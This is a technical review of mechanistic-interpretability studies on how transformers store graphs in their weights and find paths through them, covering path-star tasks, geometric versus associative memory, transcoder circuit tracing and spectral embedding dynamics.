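Each training sequence lists the goal node, the start node, and then the rest of the path. For a route from node 4 to node 2 through nodes 3 and 6, the sequence is 2, 4, 3, 6, 2, followed by a token indicating that a path exists. The training data included every edge as a path of length one, so it covered the whole graph. In the main experiments, it also included all paths between a fifth of the connected node pairs. The test pairs came from the rest.

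Khona and colleagues used a two-layer transformer for most of their experiments. To study the mechanism, they cut it down to one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, using the same embedding table for input and output. This smaller model was 99.6 per cent accurate on 500 held-out pairs of start and goal nodes. When they varied the number of dimensions in the node vectors, they found a fairly abrupt threshold at about 20, above which the model could handle all the held-out pairs.

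### How the model picks the next node

1. The attention head puts most of its weight on two tokens, the goal and the current node. It can ignore the rest of the route because, in a DAG, how the model reached a node has no bearing on where it should go next.
2. The head multiplies the vectors of these two nodes by its value matrix W_V, which gives v_goal and v_current, and adds the results together.
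3. The model takes the inner product (another name for the dot product) of this sum with every node's row in the token table. The node with the highest score comes next, and the process repeats from there.

The score of a candidate node x, with table row e(x), therefore splits into two parts:

score(x) = v_goal · e(x) + v_current · e(x).

The first part can encode how well x leads to the goal, and the second can encode whether the current node has an edge to x. In an invented example, the current node has edges to A and B but not to C, so the second part gives A and B 5 each and gives C −5. If the first part gives 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 2 to C, the totals are 6, 5.5 and −3. The model moves to A, even though C is closer to the goal.

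Khona and colleagues had expected a split like this from probability theory. By Bayes' rule,

log P(x | goal, current) = log P(goal | x, current) + log P(x, current) − log P(goal, current).

The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the choice. The middle term depends on the edges, and the first depends on whether x leads to the goal. The two-layer model also learned about edges and goals at different times. It first stopped moving along edges that don't exist, and it began to get better at ending at the right node only from around the 200th training step.

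To check whether the goal part measures distance, they plotted v_goal · e(x) against the average path length between x and the goal. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.106, so the inner product fell by about 0.1 for each extra step. This would explain why the model's routes were shorter on average than the real paths between the same nodes.

The slope is limited evidence because it depends on the scale of the vectors and doesn't show how closely the points follow the line. If we treat it as a difference in logits, a node one step nearer to the goal is only about 11 per cent more likely to be chosen, though that is enough to decide between otherwise equal nodes when the model always takes the top-scoring one. The fit also leaves out nodes that can't reach the goal, because they have no path length, yet these are the nodes the model most needs to avoid.

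### Rebuilding the paths from the vectors

Khona and colleagues then ran the rule on its own. Their simplified algorithm gives the goal and the current node equal weight and ignores every other token. It also leaves out the residual connection, which in the full model adds the current node's own vector to the sum. The algorithm was 99.8 per cent accurate on the 500 held-out pairs, getting one more pair right than the full model. On 2,000 held-out pairs, over 75 per cent of its paths were identical to the full model's.

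The 75 per cent figure is more informative because many pairs of nodes in this graph have several valid routes between them, and an unrelated method that also worked would often choose a different one. The remaining paths show that the omitted parts of the network affect which route the model takes, though they hardly affect whether it reaches its destination.

The rebuilt paths are stronger evidence than a correlation between inner products and path lengths, because they show that the vectors are enough to produce the behaviour when combined roughly as the model combines them. Unlike a probe, the algorithm has no parameters fitted to the graph, so it can't have learned the graph by itself.

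But it doesn't show that distance is the property that matters. The algorithm uses each whole vector, and it would work just as well if the vectors were arbitrary labels and W_V were a lookup table. The product v_current · e(x) has the same form as the associative memory formula, with a matrix between two node vectors. Any kind of memory would need such a matrix here, because a plain dot product is symmetric and the edges of a DAG are directed.

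### The same score as a lookup table

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers on almost the same task but interprets a similar score in the opposite way. It analyses a simplified transformer whose node vectors are at right angles to one another, as in associative memory. The score of x is then the sum of entries from two matrices, the first looked up by the current node and the second by the goal. The paper proves that gradient descent keeps lowering only the entries for combinations that never occur in training. The first matrix ends up recording the edges, and the second records which nodes appeared on training paths to each goal.

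The same pattern appeared in ordinary one-layer transformers with learned vectors. With a 100-node graph and 120-dimensional vectors, the large entries in the edge matrix matched the real edges. In the goal matrix, nodes that could reach the goal but had never appeared on a training path to it scored about the same as nodes that couldn't reach it. Accuracy was usually much lower on node pairs that could be connected only by joining several pieces of training paths.

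A model with a good map of distances should do better on such pairs, but Khona and colleagues' test probably contained few of them. The training data included every path for a fifth of the pairs, so for most held-out pairs, some neighbour of the start had probably appeared on a training path to the goal. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also note that the training and test paths overlap, which may have let the model combine parts of paths from its training data.

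The threshold of 20 dimensions is better evidence against a pure lookup. At that size W_V has 400 entries, and the graph has about 1,000 edges. By a rough capacity result that Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite, a layer can store about one association between arbitrary vectors per parameter, so the node vectors must hold much of the graph. At 64 dimensions, the largest size tested, W_V has 4,096 entries and a list of the edges would fit.

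### What the training paths supplied

Even if the vectors form a map, we can't tell whether it came from the way the model stores edges or from the task. Each training path pairs a goal with nodes many steps away, so training directly rewards the model for relating distant nodes. The paths also vary in length, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the short ones as an implicit curriculum for the longer ones. They found that a global geometry can form in models trained only on edges, so path training isn't necessary for one, though it may have produced the map here. The model in *Spectral Journey* (2025) finds shortest paths in a very similar way, but it uses edge vectors instead of node vectors.

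*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. They planned routes well, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs looked little like the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the internals of a similar model, trained on random walks, and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan, even though the model navigated unreliably. A bad map reconstructed from outputs may therefore mean that the model uses its internal map badly, and finding a good internal map doesn't show that the model can navigate by it.

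### Tracing a path through a deeper network

Larger transformers have feed-forward blocks and several layers, so we can't usually write their predictions as one short formula. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) studies five-layer models on graph tasks by replacing their feed-forward blocks with components that are easier to interpret.

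The replacement is a transcoder, which approximates a block's output as a weighted sum of a few vectors chosen from a large set (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with the block's input largely determines how active the feature is, and the feature adds its decoder vector to the output in proportion to its activity. Training rewards a close match to the real block and penalises having many features active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

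An attribution graph is a diagram of the model's computation for one prediction, not of the data. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge's weight is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection, so a feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the output.

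Dai and colleagues built their prompts from a fixed "backbone" graph. Each prompt listed the edges of a small subgraph, with at most 10 nodes in the path task, followed by a start node, an end node and the shortest path between them. The model could therefore use the edges in the prompt, its memory of the backbone, or both. In one example the path ran from 4 through 5 to 7, and the attribution graph for the prediction of 5 showed the model combining the edges 4–5 and 5–7, which they call token merging. Merging tended to happen in deeper layers when the graph was denser. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces a path between the same two nodes and concludes that the model looks back through the prompt for the relevant nodes.

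These traces don't explain how the model picks the two useful edges out of the list, which is the hard part of the path task. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed when they build an attribution graph, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. In their example, a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because the two words came together earlier, but the attribution graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally".

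A more serious problem is that the transcoder may not compute its answer the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. On a graph task, we often want to know whether the model joins edges in several steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features nearly duplicate single neurons of the original block. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the block's computation poorly.

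Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their attribution graphs by changing a feature's activity in the real model and seeing whether the effects match those predicted. Dai and colleagues instead measured the share of tokens selected by the tracer that were relevant to the answer, and found it was 94 per cent in a task with labelled nodes. This shows that the traces are plausible, but not that the model's predictions depend on the steps in the traces.

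### Memorised edges and longer paths

The evidence that these models memorised edges is stronger because it doesn't depend on the transcoder. When Dai and colleagues gave a model trained on paths a single node and no edges, it predicted that node's neighbours, which it could only have known from its weights. The traces also suggest where the edges are stored. With 96 dimensions, the recall of neighbours was spread across the layers, while with 192 the embedding layer alone could supply all of them. The single-node test covers only direct neighbours, so it can't show whether the model has a map of the whole graph or just a lookup table of edges.

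The models also memorised the backbone before they learned to follow the prompt. In one experiment, the backbone had 10 nodes and each prompt left out 40 or 60 per cent of its edges. Early in training, the model could find a valid path through the backbone for every test pair when given only the start and end nodes. It took longer to learn to use only the edges listed in the prompt.

Dai and colleagues used a backbone of 50 nodes and trained a model on paths of 3 to 5 hops. The model could produce valid paths of more than 10 hops, and some of its paths used edges that were in the backbone but not in the prompt. They suggest that the model follows high-probability paths rather than strictly the shortest ones, even though it was trained on shortest paths.

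Valid paths of more than 10 hops don't show that the model can navigate to more distant goals than any in training, because the backbone has a density of 0.2 or 0.4, and in a random graph of 50 nodes with either density, almost every pair is within three hops. Such a path is therefore nearly always a long detour, whereas the model that Khona and colleagues studied tended to take short routes. A model with only a lookup table of edges could produce these detours by following one real edge after another until it happened to reach the goal.

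## A path-star graph memorised in the weights

The model that Khona and colleagues studied learned from routes as well as edges, so the routes may have taught it which nodes lie far apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed as much of this help as they could. They chose a graph in which finding a route takes a long chain of steps, kept the test routes separate from the training routes, and in one experiment gave the model feedback only on the first step. The model still found the routes, and they argue that the arrangement of its node vectors made this possible.

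### A graph designed to defeat next-token prediction

A path-star graph has a central node, the root, and many separate arms of equal length leading away from it. The last node on each arm is a leaf. Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the graph in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). In their task, each prompt lists the edges of a new path-star graph, then names the root and one leaf, and the model has to write the path between them.

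This is easy to do by hand, working backward from the goal. Suppose one arm runs from the root R through a and b to c, another runs from R through d and e to f, and the goal is c. Only b leads to c, only a leads to b, and a is joined to R, so the path is R, a, b, c. Going forward from R, the only choice is between a and d, because every later node has at most one onward edge.

Those easy later steps make the first step hard to learn. In ordinary next-token training, the model is given the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next node. To predict b, it can find a in the list of edges and copy what follows, which an induction circuit does well. Once it has learned this shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to plan, and it has to learn the choice between a and d without any training signal for working part of the way back from the goal. The models learned to pick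 an arm at random and follow it to the end.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning full parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard for gradient descent because a model that uses all but one of the bits does no better than guessing. But the failure depends on the details of training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) describes alternative settings in which models learn the task with the correct path still visible during training. Training on several samples of the same graph with different goals helped.

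### One fixed graph and unseen leaves

Noroozizadeh and colleagues moved the task into the weights. They used a single path-star graph throughout training and never listed its edges in the prompt. The training data had two parts:

- Edge examples consist of two tokens, a node and one of its neighbours. They cover every edge in the graph, in both directions.
- Path examples start with a leaf, followed by a few blank "pause" tokens that give the model extra room to compute. The target is the whole path from the root to that leaf.

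The path examples covered 75 per cent of the leaves, and the test used the other 25 per cent. The arms meet only at the root, so no edge of a test path appears in any training path. The training data contained each of those edges separately, but never two of them in the same sequence.

The main model was a transformer with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 384-dimensional vectors, with one embedding table for both input and output. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes with 10,000 arms, it chose the correct first node after the root for as many as 100 per cent of the unseen leaves. Its accuracy was always far above that of a random guess, which would be right once in 10,000 tries. When the graph was given in the prompt, the same kind of model stayed at chance even on graphs with a few arms.

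The model can learn the first node after the root without feedback on the later nodes. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave feedback only on that first node, accuracy on unseen leaves still reached 100 per cent in the best case. With feedback on the whole path, the model learned the nodes in no particular order. If the later nodes had taught it to work back from the leaf, it should have learned the last nodes first and the first node last, as models do in the prompt version when they are trained without seeing the correct path so far.

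Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried a harder graph than the path-star, the tree-star, in which every node on the way to a leaf has two children, so the model must choose at each step. Accuracy was well above chance, but lower when the test paths came from branches that no training path had entered. Both graphs are symbolic and unusually regular, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the result extends to other graphs, large pretrained models or natural language.

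### Many lookups or one comparison

With an associative memory, the model would have to find the first node by looking up the leaf's parent, then that node's parent, and so on. For a leaf five steps from the root, this would take four lookups inside a single prediction.

A transformer with enough layers can represent such a chain, but learning it should be very hard. If one link in a chain of four lookups is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so the loss hardly improves until every link is right. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, and the gradient gives almost no information about which one is right. This argument is an intuition and not a theorem. Most existing proofs show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, but not that a particular function is, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open how to connect these proofs to their task.

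To test the intuition, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token table at its random starting values and trained the rest of the model. The model still hadn't learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data, a result they call preliminary. This suggests that the model needs to arrange its node vectors, but freezing the table also removes a large share of the trainable weights. For 50,000 nodes, the table has about 19 million entries, nearly as many as there are weights in all 12 layers, if the layers have the usual proportions.

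A geometric memory makes the task much easier. Suppose all the nodes on an arm have nearly the same vector, and the vectors of different arms are at right angles. The leaf's dot product is then about 1 with any node on its arm and about 0 with any other node. If the model adds 1 to the score of every neighbour of the root, the correct first node scores about 2. The first nodes of the other arms score about 1, as do the other nodes on the leaf's arm, and everything else scores about 0. The length of the arm no longer matters. The sum has the same form as the goal and current-node scores in the model that Khona and colleagues studied.

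The benefit of pause tokens doesn't fit this account as well. Accuracy rose sooner with more of them, and the main runs used between five and ten. A single comparison shouldn't need much extra computation, so the real model may be doing something more complex.

### The arms in the token table

If the arms form clusters, a leaf's vector should be closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms. Noroozizadeh and colleagues plotted the similarities as a heatmap, with leaves as rows and first nodes as columns, and the arms in the same order on both axes. Similarity was clearly higher on the diagonal, where both nodes belong to the same arm, even for arms that no path example had covered.

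On the 50,000-node graph, a leaf is four hops from the first node of its arm. One round of neighbour averaging cannot produce this diagonal across that distance, but two rounds could.

The diagonal was still there when they trained the model on edges alone. It was even stronger in Mamba, a sequence model without attention. When they took a transformer trained only on edges and then trained it on paths, its accuracy on unseen leaves was briefly high, then fell sharply. They attribute the fall to the damage that later training often does to stored facts, and for the main experiments they mixed edge and path examples from the start. The brief peak still suggests that edge training alone had arranged the vectors well enough for the model to find routes.

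The arrangement is easier to see in four tiny graphs: a path-star with four arms, a four-by-four grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two disconnected pieces. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained three kinds of small model on the edges of each graph: a one-layer transformer, a small Mamba model, and a linear network with a single matrix between its input and output tables. All the models learned every edge, and their node vectors formed recognisable maps of the graphs. On the ring, the similarity between two nodes' vectors in the transformer's table fell gradually with distance and was lowest for nodes on opposite sides.

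### Edges in both directions

For the large path-star graph, the model needed training on each edge in both directions. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it only on edges pointing away from the root, it did poorly at producing paths between root and leaf in either direction. When they trained it only on edges pointing towards the root, it could often produce a path from leaf to root, particularly on smaller graphs, but not from root to leaf.

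They connect the first failure with the reversal curse, in which a language model trained to recall B from A tends to fail at recalling A from B. They suspect that the missing edges hurt either the geometry or the model's ability to retrieve what it has stored. There may also be a simpler reason. A leaf has no outgoing edge, so if training uses only outward edges, a held-out leaf appears there only as something to predict, and the model first receives it as input in the test.

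Training on edges in both directions doesn't reveal the answer, because each example still contains only two adjacent nodes. On the tiny graphs, a transformer trained on only one direction still formed a map of the graph.

### Why not a lookup table?

A lookup table would predict the edges just as well as a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four natural explanations for why training still produces the map, and reject all of them.

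The maps also form in models trained only on edges, so they can form without a task that rewards relating distant nodes. In the mixed training, they extend to arms that appear in no path example.

The model seems to have enough room for a lookup table. By the rough rule of one association per parameter, a single matrix of 384 by 384 can hold about 147,000 associations, and a graph of 50,000 nodes needs only about 100,000, counting both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested this directly on the tiny graphs. They froze the token table so that the model could learn only by storing edges in its one remaining matrix, and it learned them all. The map also does not depend on two common methods of regularisation, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. With both switched off, a linear network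 with 512 dimensions still formed a map of the 15-node ring.

A third possibility is that gradient descent finds the map first because it is easier to reach. Here the evidence points the other way. Take a simple loss that only rewards high scores for real edges:

loss = − sum over edges (u, v) of Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

Its gradient with respect to W is minus the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over the edges. If W starts at zero, one gradient step makes it a multiple of that sum, which is the matrix of an associative memory. Trained with the standard next-token loss and a frozen token table, the linear network learned every edge of the tiny graphs within two steps. When the token table could also change, a map of the tiny path-star took about 100 steps to form, and across all four graphs it took about 200.

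These step counts come from different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. The lookup table needed a rate of 0.1, which was too high for the maps. They formed at 0.01 and 0.001. Two steps at 0.1 move the weights about as far as 20 steps at 0.01, so the lookup table still forms much sooner than the map at that rate. At 0.001, the equivalent would be 200 steps, the same as for the map. The lookup table's speed also depends on the model being wide. With 32 dimensions instead of 512, the lookup table took roughly 500 steps on the tiny path-star and the grid.

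Noroozizadeh and colleagues also suggest that models typically store a graph as a lookup table first and rearrange it into a map later. The two-step result shows that a model can easily learn a lookup table, but not that an unfrozen model learns one before it forms a map. They base this order partly on earlier studies in which transformers learned individual facts well before they could combine two of them. They see graph memorisation as a minimal example of grokking, in which a model fits its training data early and develops more general abilities only much later.

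The last explanation is that a map is more compact than a lookup table. In many tasks a general rule is far shorter than a list of examples, and the difference grows with the amount of data. But the edges of these graphs follow no rule that would let the model infer a missing edge, so a map saves much less space. A lookup table needs about |E| log |V| bits, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes, because it stores a node for each edge. A map with m dimensions and Δ distinguishable positions per dimension needs |V| m log Δ bits.

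On a ring of 60 nodes, the lookup table takes about 354 bits if it stores each edge in one direction and 709 if it stores both. A two-dimensional map with 30 positions per dimension takes about 589. Noroozizadeh and colleagues get a similar result when they measure complexity by the size of the weights. The lookup table is at most about twice as complex as the map, and only when it stores both directions. A transformer trained on just one direction still formed a map, so the difference in complexity can't fully explain why maps form.

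The argument applies only to sparse graphs, which have about as many edges as nodes. In a dense graph, a lookup table has many more entries than there are nodes, so a map may well be more compact. The map may also be simpler by another measure, such as how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. In a summary for a general audience, Noroozizadeh and colleagues write that they do not know why the model learns a map instead of a lookup table.

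### A simpler model with no room for a lookup

They make more progress on the narrower question of how training on single edges can produce a map of the whole graph. For this they use a version of Node2Vec, which gives each node a vector so that nearby nodes have high dot products. Their version has one token table, used for both input and output, with nothing in between. The logit for v given u is the dot product of their vectors, and the model trains only on edges, with the standard next-token loss.

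With no middle matrix, the usual associative memory is impossible. A contrived one is still possible if there are at least as many dimensions as edges. It uses the local vectors described earlier, with one coordinate for each edge. The model had 100 dimensions, more than enough for the ring's 15 edges, but it learned a global map. Its maps were much cleaner than the transformer's and closely matched the slow eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian.

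Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformer has the same tendency towards slow eigenvectors but learns a mixture of a map and a lookup table. If so, there may be ways to make transformer memory more geometric. We can't use the two-layer model to study how the two kinds of storage compete, because it leaves out the matrix in which a lookup table would form.

### How training filters out the fast patterns

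Let V be the token table, with one row per node, and let P be the matrix of the model's current predictions, in which row u holds the probabilities of each next node after u. The true probabilities are D⁻¹A, the adjacency matrix with each row divided by the node's number of edges. Training then changes the vectors at the rate

V̇ = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

and η is the learning rate. If the model gives an edge too little probability, the corresponding entry of C is positive and the two nodes' vectors move towards each other. If it gives a pair too much, they move apart.

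The product D⁻¹AV replaces every node's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors, so each training step includes a round of local averaging. Over many steps, information travels along chains of edges between nodes that never appear together in the data. This averaging is part of how the weights come to store the graph, although when the graph is given in the prompt, the same kind of averaging is a reason to doubt that a map means very much.

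The six-node ring shows where the process ends. If the starting vectors are long and nearly at right angles, each node has by far its highest dot product with itself, so the model predicts that every node follows itself, and P is close to the identity matrix. C is then approximately −L, whose eigenvalues are 0 for the constant pattern, −1 for the circle, −3 for the two-wave pattern and −4 for the alternating one. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the strengths of the last three by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If C stayed the same, ten steps would leave 35 per cent of the circle, 3 per cent of the two-wave pattern and less than 1 per cent of the alternating one.

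The circle survives because C changes during training. If C stayed fixed, the circle would eventually fade too. As the vectors shrink and become less orthogonal, the model spreads its probability from each node to the others, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. By direct calculation, the circle's eigenvalue reaches zero when the circle's squared radius is about 1.16. At that point the eigenvalues of the two-wave and alternating patterns are still about −1.3 and −2.1, so both continue to fade. Training converges with only the circle left, even with no limit on the number of dimensions.

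The product CV vanishes because C becomes zero along the patterns that remain in V. C itself never becomes zero, because the softmax can't give zero probability to a node following itself. On the six-node ring, the model then gives a probability of 39 per cent to the node itself, 22 per cent to each neighbour, 7 per cent to each node two hops away and 4 per cent to the opposite node. These predictions are poor, but apart from the constant pattern they come entirely from a map.

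Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove the formula for V̇. The rest of their account combines approximation with observation:

- C starts close to the negative Laplacian only if the initial vectors are large enough and nearly orthogonal.
- They observe, but do not prove, that P + Pᵀ and VVᵀ keep the same eigenvectors throughout training. On a ring this follows from symmetry if the starting vectors have equal length and are exactly at right angles, but on an irregular graph it isn't obvious why it should hold.
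- Their argument that the slow patterns reach zero first is informal. It assumes that nodes have similar numbers of edges and vectors of similar length, although they find that the behaviour also occurs without these assumptions.

They leave open exactly which map the model converges to, and how fast. In practice, the constant pattern's eigenvalue can be slightly above zero, so the pattern grows slowly, and all the nodes may collapse onto one vector after very long training. Earlier theories of such embeddings mostly derived the slow eigenvectors by assuming a narrow table, explicit regularisation or training on distant pairs, none of which applies here.

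*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds on these findings with a theory for facts that involve several types of relation. In its models, an entity's vector is roughly the sum of the vectors of its attributes, and a feed-forward block picks out the attribute that answers the question.

### Zigzags in trained models

The maps in deeper models are often less tidy than the Node2Vec circle. On rings and grids, Noroozizadeh and colleagues often found the alternating pattern, which keeps a node from predicting itself, among the strongest directions.

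The eigenvalues of a 15-node ring's adjacency matrix show why the zigzag can be so strong. A pattern can't alternate perfectly around an odd ring, but the one that comes closest still has an eigenvalue of −1.96, compared with 1.83 for the circle. A model with separate input and output tables tends to favour the patterns whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, so the zigzag comes out slightly ahead of the circle.

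With self-edges, the zigzag's eigenvalue becomes −0.96 and the circle's becomes 2.83. In the ring experiment, self-edges smoothed the heatmap and weakened the fast patterns in the vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest this effect could also explain an earlier finding that transformers combine facts better when their training data includes statements of identity.

A perfect alternating pattern divides the nodes into two groups so that every edge runs from one group to the other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this a bipartite geometric memory, to distinguish it from the global kind, and they leave open whether it helps a model reason.

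### How the training settings change the result

The same network can end up with either kind of memory. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the 512-dimensional linear network on the ring for 10,000 steps under a range of settings. The first column of the table gives the standard deviation of the random values used to initialise the token embeddings.

| Starting spread | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
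|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Global map, geometric margin 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker map |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table, geometric margin −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

The margin of 7.87 confirms that the first network stored the ring in its vectors. The negative margin in the third row wouldn't rule out a map on its own, but the vectors there were also nearly at right angles to one another and spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, as random vectors would be.

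The two margins come from runs that differ in both starting spread and learning rate. In the second row, only the learning rate was lowered, which weakened the map but did not produce a lookup table. Producing one also required the larger starting spread.

The reason may be the length of the vectors. With 512 dimensions, a spread of 1 gives vectors about 22.6 long, and a spread of 0.02 gives vectors about 0.45 long. The logit Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) multiplies W by two of these vectors, so when they are long, a tiny change in W is enough to store an edge. The model can then fit the data before its token table has changed much. When the vectors are short, the same change in W has much less effect on the logit, so the table has to change too. A higher learning rate or strong weight decay also moves the table away from its random start.

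Perfect recall of a graph therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of memory a model has. Reddy and colleagues found no matching geometry in transformers that had memorised chains and rings.

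## Chains and rings memorised without a matching geometry

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small models on the edges of a ring and found the ring's shape in the node vectors. Reddy and colleagues trained transformers on almost the same task. Their models also learned every edge, but the distances between the node vectors were almost unrelated to distances around the ring. Either the two groups measured different things, or some detail of the training determines whether the node vectors take on the ring's shape.

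### Five families of graph

In the main experiment, the graphs had 60 nodes and the model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers and 128-dimensional vectors. Its whole input was a single node, and it had to predict one of that node's successors, the nodes its edges lead to. The graphs came from five families:

- In a chain, each node leads only to the next one.
- In a ring, the last node also leads back to the first.
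- A star has a hub joined to 59 leaves.
- In a 3-regular graph, every node has three edges, placed at random.
- A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring lattice, in which each node is joined to the two nearest nodes on either side. Each edge then has a 20 per cent chance of moving to a random node, which creates a few long-range shortcuts.

Edges ran both ways in the Watts–Strogatz graphs and one way in the other four families. In a later experiment, Reddy and colleagues made all the edges two-way. The model's top prediction was a real successor more than 99.9 per cent of the time in every family.

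The table gives the Spearman correlation between hop distance and vector distance in the final layer. It omits the star, where the correlation is undefined. A symmetry is a relabelling of the nodes that leaves the set of edges unchanged, and the count of symmetries includes the one that keeps every label as it is.

| Graph | One-way edges | Two-way edges | Symmetries of the two-way graph |
|---|---|---|---|
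| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.15 | 120 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ring lattice, no edges moved | – | 0.56 | 120 |
| Watts–Strogatz | – | 0.63 to 0.66 | 1 |

The scores for one-way chains and rings stayed near zero (below 0.1) with 32, 64 and 256 dimensions, on graphs of 16 and 150 nodes, and at every layer of the main model.

In a multi-step variant, the model read walks of eight nodes and predicted the next node at each position. Chains scored 0.02, rings 0.01, 3-regular graphs 0.38 and Watts–Strogatz graphs 0.52. The variant adds little for chains and rings because each node has only one successor, so the earlier part of the walk doesn't help to predict it.

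The architecture affected the score less than the graph did. When the input is a single node, the transformer can attend to only one position, so it is effectively a deep feed-forward network. On Watts–Strogatz graphs, removing attention lowered the score only from 0.63 to 0.57. A two-layer network scored 0.62, a token table followed by one linear layer scored 0.55, and a lookup table with no weights shared between nodes scored 0.21. On the chain, all five models scored between −0.01 and 0.04.

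The 3-regular scores are much less stable, falling from 0.62 with 32 dimensions to 0.28 with 256. On graphs of 150 nodes, the score fell further, to 0.11. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the size of the graph, but they also widened the vectors to 384 dimensions, which could explain the drop equally well. The training target also affects the scores. When they trained the model to give equal probability to all of a node's successors, 3-regular and Watts–Strogatz graphs both scored 0.51.

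### Would a perfect circle have scored well?

On a one-way ring of 60 nodes, it takes one hop to get from node 0 to node 1 but 59 to get back, so no single distance between their vectors can match both.

How much this distorts the score depends on which pairs go into the correlation. If every pair counts in both directions, each distance between vectors is matched once with k hops and once with 60 − k, and a perfect circle scores exactly zero, so a score of 0.04 would be uninformative. If each pair counts only once, from the lower-numbered node to the higher, a perfect circle scores 0.74 by direct calculation.

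The published figures suggest the second method. Reddy and colleagues also report how much the ratio of vector distance to hop distance varies, as its standard deviation divided by its mean. If all the vectors are equally far apart, this should be 1.54 when each pair counts once and 1.85 when it counts twice. For the ring, they report 1.542 in an encoder-decoder version of the model, whose vectors were very nearly equidistant. The score could therefore have detected a circle, but it did not.

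The distortion score is uninformative here because, on a one-way ring of 60 nodes, a perfect circle and a set of equidistant vectors both have a distortion of exactly 59. The reported value is 62.

Comparing neighbours with other nodes is more useful, since it avoids long hop distances. In the trained model, a node's distance to its neighbour averaged 96 per cent of its distance to other nodes. On a perfect circle of 60 nodes, the figure would be about 8 per cent.

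The chain doesn't have this problem, because only one direction of each pair has a path and the other is excluded. A straight line would have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a distortion of 1. Equidistant vectors would have a distortion of 59, close to the reported 64.

Two-way edges remove the problem for the ring as well. A perfect circle would then score 1, with a distortion of 1.6, while equidistant vectors would have a distortion of 30. The model's vectors scored 0.15, with a distortion of 36.5. Reddy and colleagues are therefore right that a transformer can memorise a chain or a ring perfectly without arranging its vectors by distance.

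### Interchangeable nodes

Reddy and colleagues argue that the pattern depends on how interchangeable the nodes are. All nodes on a ring have equivalent positions, so many different arrangements of the vectors predict the edges equally well, and training does not favour one that follows distance. In irregular graphs, such as Watts–Strogatz graphs, each node has a distinct role, which they argue leaves fewer arrangements that predict the edges well.

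The scores don't support this. The two-way ring and the ring lattice both have 120 symmetries, yet the ring scored 0.15 and the lattice 0.56. The two-way chain has only two symmetries and scored about the same as the ring. The 3-regular graphs have no symmetries except the identity, and they scored lower than the lattice.

Reddy and colleagues see support in the result of moving some of the lattice's edges. When each edge had a 10 per cent chance of being moved, the symmetries disappeared and the score rose from 0.56 to 0.64. But the lattice's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, which is larger than the rise. Moving edges also shortens the paths between nodes, which could affect the correlation by itself.

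A more basic difficulty is that a symmetry of a graph preserves all its hop distances. If a circle of vectors matches the ring, relabelling its nodes by one of the ring's symmetries only rotates or reflects the circle, so it matches just as well. The arrangements that don't match distance come from shuffling the nodes in ways that aren't symmetries, and an irregular graph allows just as many such shuffles as a ring does.

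They recognise that symmetry can't be the whole explanation, since a one-way chain has no symmetries either and still scored 0.04. For such cases they say that the task makes the nodes interchangeable, and measure this by target entropy, the average uncertainty about the next node. Target entropy is 0 for one-way chains and rings, 0.63 for one-way 3-regular graphs and 1.37 for Watts–Strogatz graphs. The scores follow the same order. But target entropy measures how many successors a node has rather than whether nodes are interchangeable. All the nodes in the lattice are interchangeable, yet it has the highest target entropy of the three Watts–Strogatz settings, 1.39.

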